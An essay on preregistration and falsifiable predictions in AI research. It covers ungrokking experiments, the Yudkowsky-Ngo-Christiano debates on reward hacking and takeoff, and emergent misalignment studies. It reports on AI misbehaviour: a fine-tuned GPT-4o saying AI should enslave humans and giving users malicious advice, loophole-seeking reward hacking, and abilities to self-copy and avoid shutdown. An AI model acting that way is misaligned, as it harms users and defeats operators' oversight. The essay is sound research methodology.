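Li and Sreedhar (2026), in *Natural Ungrokking*, registered predictions about why a language model sometimes learns a rule and then stops following it. They trained very small models on text from the web. Early in training, a model given "Sue cried because" preferred "she" as the next word, and it got 94% of such test items right. Later in the same run it got almost none right, although the text still contained evidence for the rule. Models trained on simple children's stories kept following the rule.

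Their theory is that a model keeps a rule if the training text follows that rule often enough when it conflicts with other patterns, such as "he" being more common overall. The table shows five of their ten groups of predictions, with totals for all ten.

| Prediction | Passed | Failed | Could not score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which rules survive in the main experiment | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| The same pattern appears in other labs' models | 2 | 2 | 0 |
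| The ratio of evidence for and against a rule determines its ranking | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Removing evidence destroys a rule | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| Adding evidence restores it | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| All ten groups | 22 | 12 | 8 |

About 65% of the scorable predictions were correct. Like the State of AI Report's hit rate, this figure is hard to judge without knowing how likely outsiders thought the predictions were. Few people would have doubted one of the correct predictions, that a trace of added evidence would not restore the rule.

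The failed predictions are more informative. Li and Sreedhar had predicted that adding enough evidence to the web text would bring the rule back. It did not, even at three times the density at which the rule survives in the children's stories. Their main finding, that a rule is easier to destroy than to restore, comes from this failed prediction. Without a record of the prediction, readers might have assumed they had expected the result all along.

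They had also written down when a result would not count. In one experiment, removing evidence for the pronoun rule also made the model worse at unrelated rules. The prediction would have passed, but they left it unscored, as they had promised.

Some of the conditions for failure were too lenient. Only a near-complete reversal would have refuted the theory about ratios outright, with the two rules with the worst ratios surviving and the two with the best collapsing. Both ordinary predictions failed without meeting this condition, and Li and Sreedhar concluded that the general idea survives. They then found another way of counting evidence that fits the results, which is accommodation. To test it, they have set aside some training runs whose results they have not looked at. But those runs use the same text and differ only in their random starting points, so a success would not show that the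 new count works for other rules or other texts.

### Who keeps the date?

Li and Sreedhar kept their predictions as dated files in *version control*, software that records every change to a set of files, and later published the files with their code. Thomas and colleagues used a public registry. Both methods leave a dated record, but they protect against different things.

With version control, readers can see the exact program that scored each prediction and the date of every amendment. For one set of experiments, Li and Sreedhar also wrote a second scoring program from scratch and checked that the two agreed before looking at real results. But version control dates normally come from the author's own computer, and an author can rewrite the history before publishing it. A registry supplies the date itself, so researchers can get both a detailed record and an independent date by registering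 a copy of the files. They can also do so by putting the files on a public server before the experiment.

In *Pre-registered tests of solid-state-physics-inspired LLM compression*, Lu (2026) used version control to date predictions about whether ideas from physics could help make language models smaller. Lu calls the date "a record, not a gate". An AI agent did the work, using software that was meant to block the paper if no prediction predated the experiment, but Lu later discovered that nobody had connected the software. Lu also reports that 17 of the project's 18 concluded studies had negative results, which is reassuring because someone using the record to promote favourite ideas would have left out most of those studies.

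Neither kind of record prevents a bad measurement. One of Lu's registered checks passed with a correlation of 0.52. Lu then found that the data included filler positions containing no text, and without them the correlation fell to 0.05.

A registration date is also weak evidence that a prediction came first if the experiment is very quick. Two of Lu's experiments produced verdicts within about 15 minutes, and one of Li and Sreedhar's training runs takes half an hour. A dishonest researcher could run such an experiment, register a prediction that matches the result, and then claim to have run it afterwards. Testing the prediction on the next model to be released makes this much harder.

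### How a threshold can protect a theory

None of these methods is enough for a theory whose most important predictions concern systems that don't exist yet. In his account of reward hacking, for example, Yudkowsky expects smarter systems to be more helpful up to a threshold, beyond which operators can no longer foresee a system's strategies and loopholes become a serious problem. Someone who thinks smarter systems will keep getting more helpful makes the same prediction about weak ones, so early helpfulness neither supports nor refutes Yudkowsky's theory.

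A system that had passed the threshold and had loopholes available but didn't exploit them would count against the theory. But it is hard to tell when a system has passed the threshold. If the only sign is that it exploits loopholes, the theory can't fail, because its defenders can always say that a well-behaved system isn't capable enough yet.

Yudkowsky's wording suggests an independent sign, namely whether the operators can foresee the system's strategies. Before training, they could list every strategy they think might earn a high reward, and afterwards compare the list with what the system did. If systems often found unlisted strategies, and the operators were nearly always happy with those strategies, that would count against the theory. Researchers could try this with existing models by choosing tasks that the operators understand poorly. Yudkowsky might reply that fooling a novice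 at one task is too different from outwitting experts at everything. That could be a fair auxiliary assumption, but he would have to state it before seeing the result.

A theorist who doesn't know where the threshold lies can still put probabilities on it. Suppose the theory starts with a 50% chance of being true. If it is true, serious loophole-seeking will begin in one of the next ten generations of models, with each equally likely. If it is false, serious loophole-seeking will never begin. After five generations without it, the theory's probability should be 33%. After nine it should be 9%, and after ten it should be zero. A theorist who says after each generation that the threshold lies somewhere in the *next* ten never has to become less confident.

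Yudkowsky expects some experiments beyond the threshold to be deadly, so both he and his critics have reason to look for predictions they can check before that point.

### What has the theory already predicted?

In 2021 Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, pressed Yudkowsky for advance predictions in a written conversation. They were discussing *expected utility theory*, in which an agent gives each possible outcome a value, weights that value by the outcome's probability, and chooses the action with the highest total. Yudkowsky thinks that AI capable of solving many new problems will tend to work roughly like this, which is part of why he expects catastrophe. Ngo asked which successful predictions showed that the theory was powerful enough to support such conclusions.

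Yudkowsky answered that expected utility theory gets little credit for its predictions because people already expected most of them from common sense. He compared it to evolutionary psychology, which predicts that people will enjoy sex. Everyone already knew that, but it could have been false, and the theory explains why it's true. He said expected utility theory similarly predicts that people want some things more than others, and that someone who wants money will look for a way around a rule that stops them making it.

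Ngo replied that any theory can fit facts like these. Yudkowsky disagreed, saying that some theories fit the past better than others if people derive the theories' predictions correctly. Ngo agreed that old data count, but said people easily overestimate how well an elegant theory fits what they already know. He thought falsifiable predictions were almost the only reliable protection against this, and was surprised that Yudkowsky didn't treat the lack of them as a weakness.

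Yudkowsky said he would love to have detailed advance predictions, and that without them he was less confident than he would be about thermodynamics. But he thought there were only two major examples to learn from, natural selection and human beings, and that people who refuse to reason from these examples end up relying on theories they never state.

Ngo's example of the kind of success he wanted was the central limit theorem, which says that the average of many independent quantities tends to follow a bell curve. The theorem came out of probability theory, and people have applied it to problems nobody had in mind at the start. Yudkowsky said that by this standard he could count every useful algorithm based on expected utility as a success, though that seemed "cheap" to him. Ngo thought such cases were better than nothing but unsatisfying.

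Yudkowsky is right that known facts can support a theory, as Mercury's orbit supported relativity, but only if rival theories fit them less well. Almost every theory of human behaviour implies that people want some things more than others, so that fact is weak evidence for any one of them. Ngo's main doubt was whether the theory applies to AI as Yudkowsky claims. He later compared that use of the theory to applying fluid dynamics to the economy because money "flows".

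A commenter on the conversation made a prediction about bacteria, many of which can turn one chemical into another and back again. If bacteria use resources efficiently, they should shut down one of the two reactions when running both would waste energy. More generally, it should be possible to give every chemical in the cell a value such that the cell suppresses any reaction that turns more valuable chemicals into less valuable ones. The commenter had not seen any data on this, so it was an advance prediction.

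The commenter expected some exceptions, but predicted that each would serve a purpose that biologists had overlooked. Another reader worried that this would let the theory's supporters explain away a failed prediction. The commenter answered that an exception with no such purpose would be "a very big strike" against the theory. This resolves the worry if someone specifies how long biologists should search for a purpose. But even complete success would show only that evolution produces efficient bacteria, not whether training produces AI that works the same way.

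Yudkowsky made one prediction about AI itself, that a large network trained until it solves many new problems will tend to weigh outcomes and probabilities, and roughly multiply the two to divide resources between conflicting plans. He qualified this with "by default, usually". The prediction would be a good test if he had said how many problems were enough and how researchers could recognise the multiplication inside a network.

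### Opposed theories that agree about next year

Yudkowsky had similar trouble finding testable disagreements with Christiano, and his attempts produced few results besides their bet on the Mathematical Olympiad. They disagreed about how abruptly AI would eventually advance, but both would forecast the next few years by extending current trends.

Christiano offered to bet on any topic in AI, science or technology. Yudkowsky expected that if he pointed to a trend, Christiano would adopt it as his own forecast, leaving them nothing to bet on. They also cared about different things. In machine translation, for example, Yudkowsky was interested in sudden improvements in what it could do, while Christiano wanted to forecast how much money it would make.

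Ajeya Cotra, who also took part, suggested choosing a set of performance measures and betting on how many would break from their trends. Yudkowsky liked the idea in principle but doubted that they could agree on what counts as a break. He also expected scores on popular benchmarks to follow their trends, partly because companies work to improve those scores.

Christiano had proposed a similar scheme, using events to which he gave a 5% chance and Yudkowsky gave a 20% chance. If five such events were independent and none happened, the odds would move towards Christiano by a factor of (0.95/0.8)⁵, or about 2.4. If exactly one happened, they would move towards Yudkowsky by a factor of 2. Five modest disagreements would have provided about one bit of evidence either way, far more than Christiano could gain from the Olympiad bet. Christiano added that if they really agreed about the near future,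 Yudkowsky shouldn't later cite a few ordinary years as evidence for his view.

Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* quotes a more exact version of the economic doubling prediction, in which world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. If the prediction failed, that would not refute Christiano outright, because he gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

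To find better questions, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together people who worry about AI risk and people who doubt it. According to *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, one of the best questions that will resolve by 2030 is whether METR or a similar group finds that AI has dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The sceptics were mostly unmoved by theoretical arguments but said that demonstrations of such abilities would change their views. However, demonstrating an ability would test only part of a theory like Yudkowsky's, which also predicts what an AI will choose to do.

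### A result that people did not expect

In one well-known safety experiment, researchers asked people what they expected before telling them the result. Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, further trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on examples of code with security flaws that the user was not told about. The model then behaved badly on subjects unrelated to code, which the researchers called *emergent misalignment*. For example, it said that AI should enslave humans and gave users malicious advice.

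Owain Evans, one of the researchers, told 80,000 Hours that they had run a small survey asking people to predict the outcome, without telling them it was surprising. The respondents did not expect it, and Evans knew of no theory or argument that had predicted it.

The survey guards against hindsight bias, but it was too small to show what researchers in general would have said. The surprise also doesn't support any particular explanation, because no one had committed in advance to a theory's prediction about the result. As *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) points out, the team found the effect by accident, and most later studies reported new cases of it without testing general principles.

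The team took some precautions against choosing its evidence after seeing the results. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026), which reuses the team's tests, lists 48 preregistered questions on subjects such as creative writing and medical advice. Another AI model scores each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment, and answers below 30 count as misaligned. One online critic still objected that the most dramatic results depended on hand-picked questions or on prompts that resembled the training code. The critic also noted that a later study with a different model found misaligned answers only about 6% of the time on the main questions.

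Later work gives some support to this worry. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) warns that the measured rate of misalignment depends on the judge, the cut-off and the questions, and that models with similar rates can misbehave in different ways. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reproduced the misalignment and at first found that a few good examples removed it almost immediately, but this was largely an effect of how long the example answers were. Once the researchers evened out the lengths, they could repeatedly make the models misaligned and then aligned again. A registered prediction about how quickly misalignment disappears would have needed an auxiliary assumption about answer length that few people would have thought to write down.

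In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues call for a science that can predict when and why training will cause such misalignment. To test a theory, someone could choose a set of examples that nobody has yet used for training. They would state what share of misaligned answers they expect and what share would prove them wrong, and fix the questions, the judge and the cut-off. They would then use the examples to train the next suitable model that a company releases.
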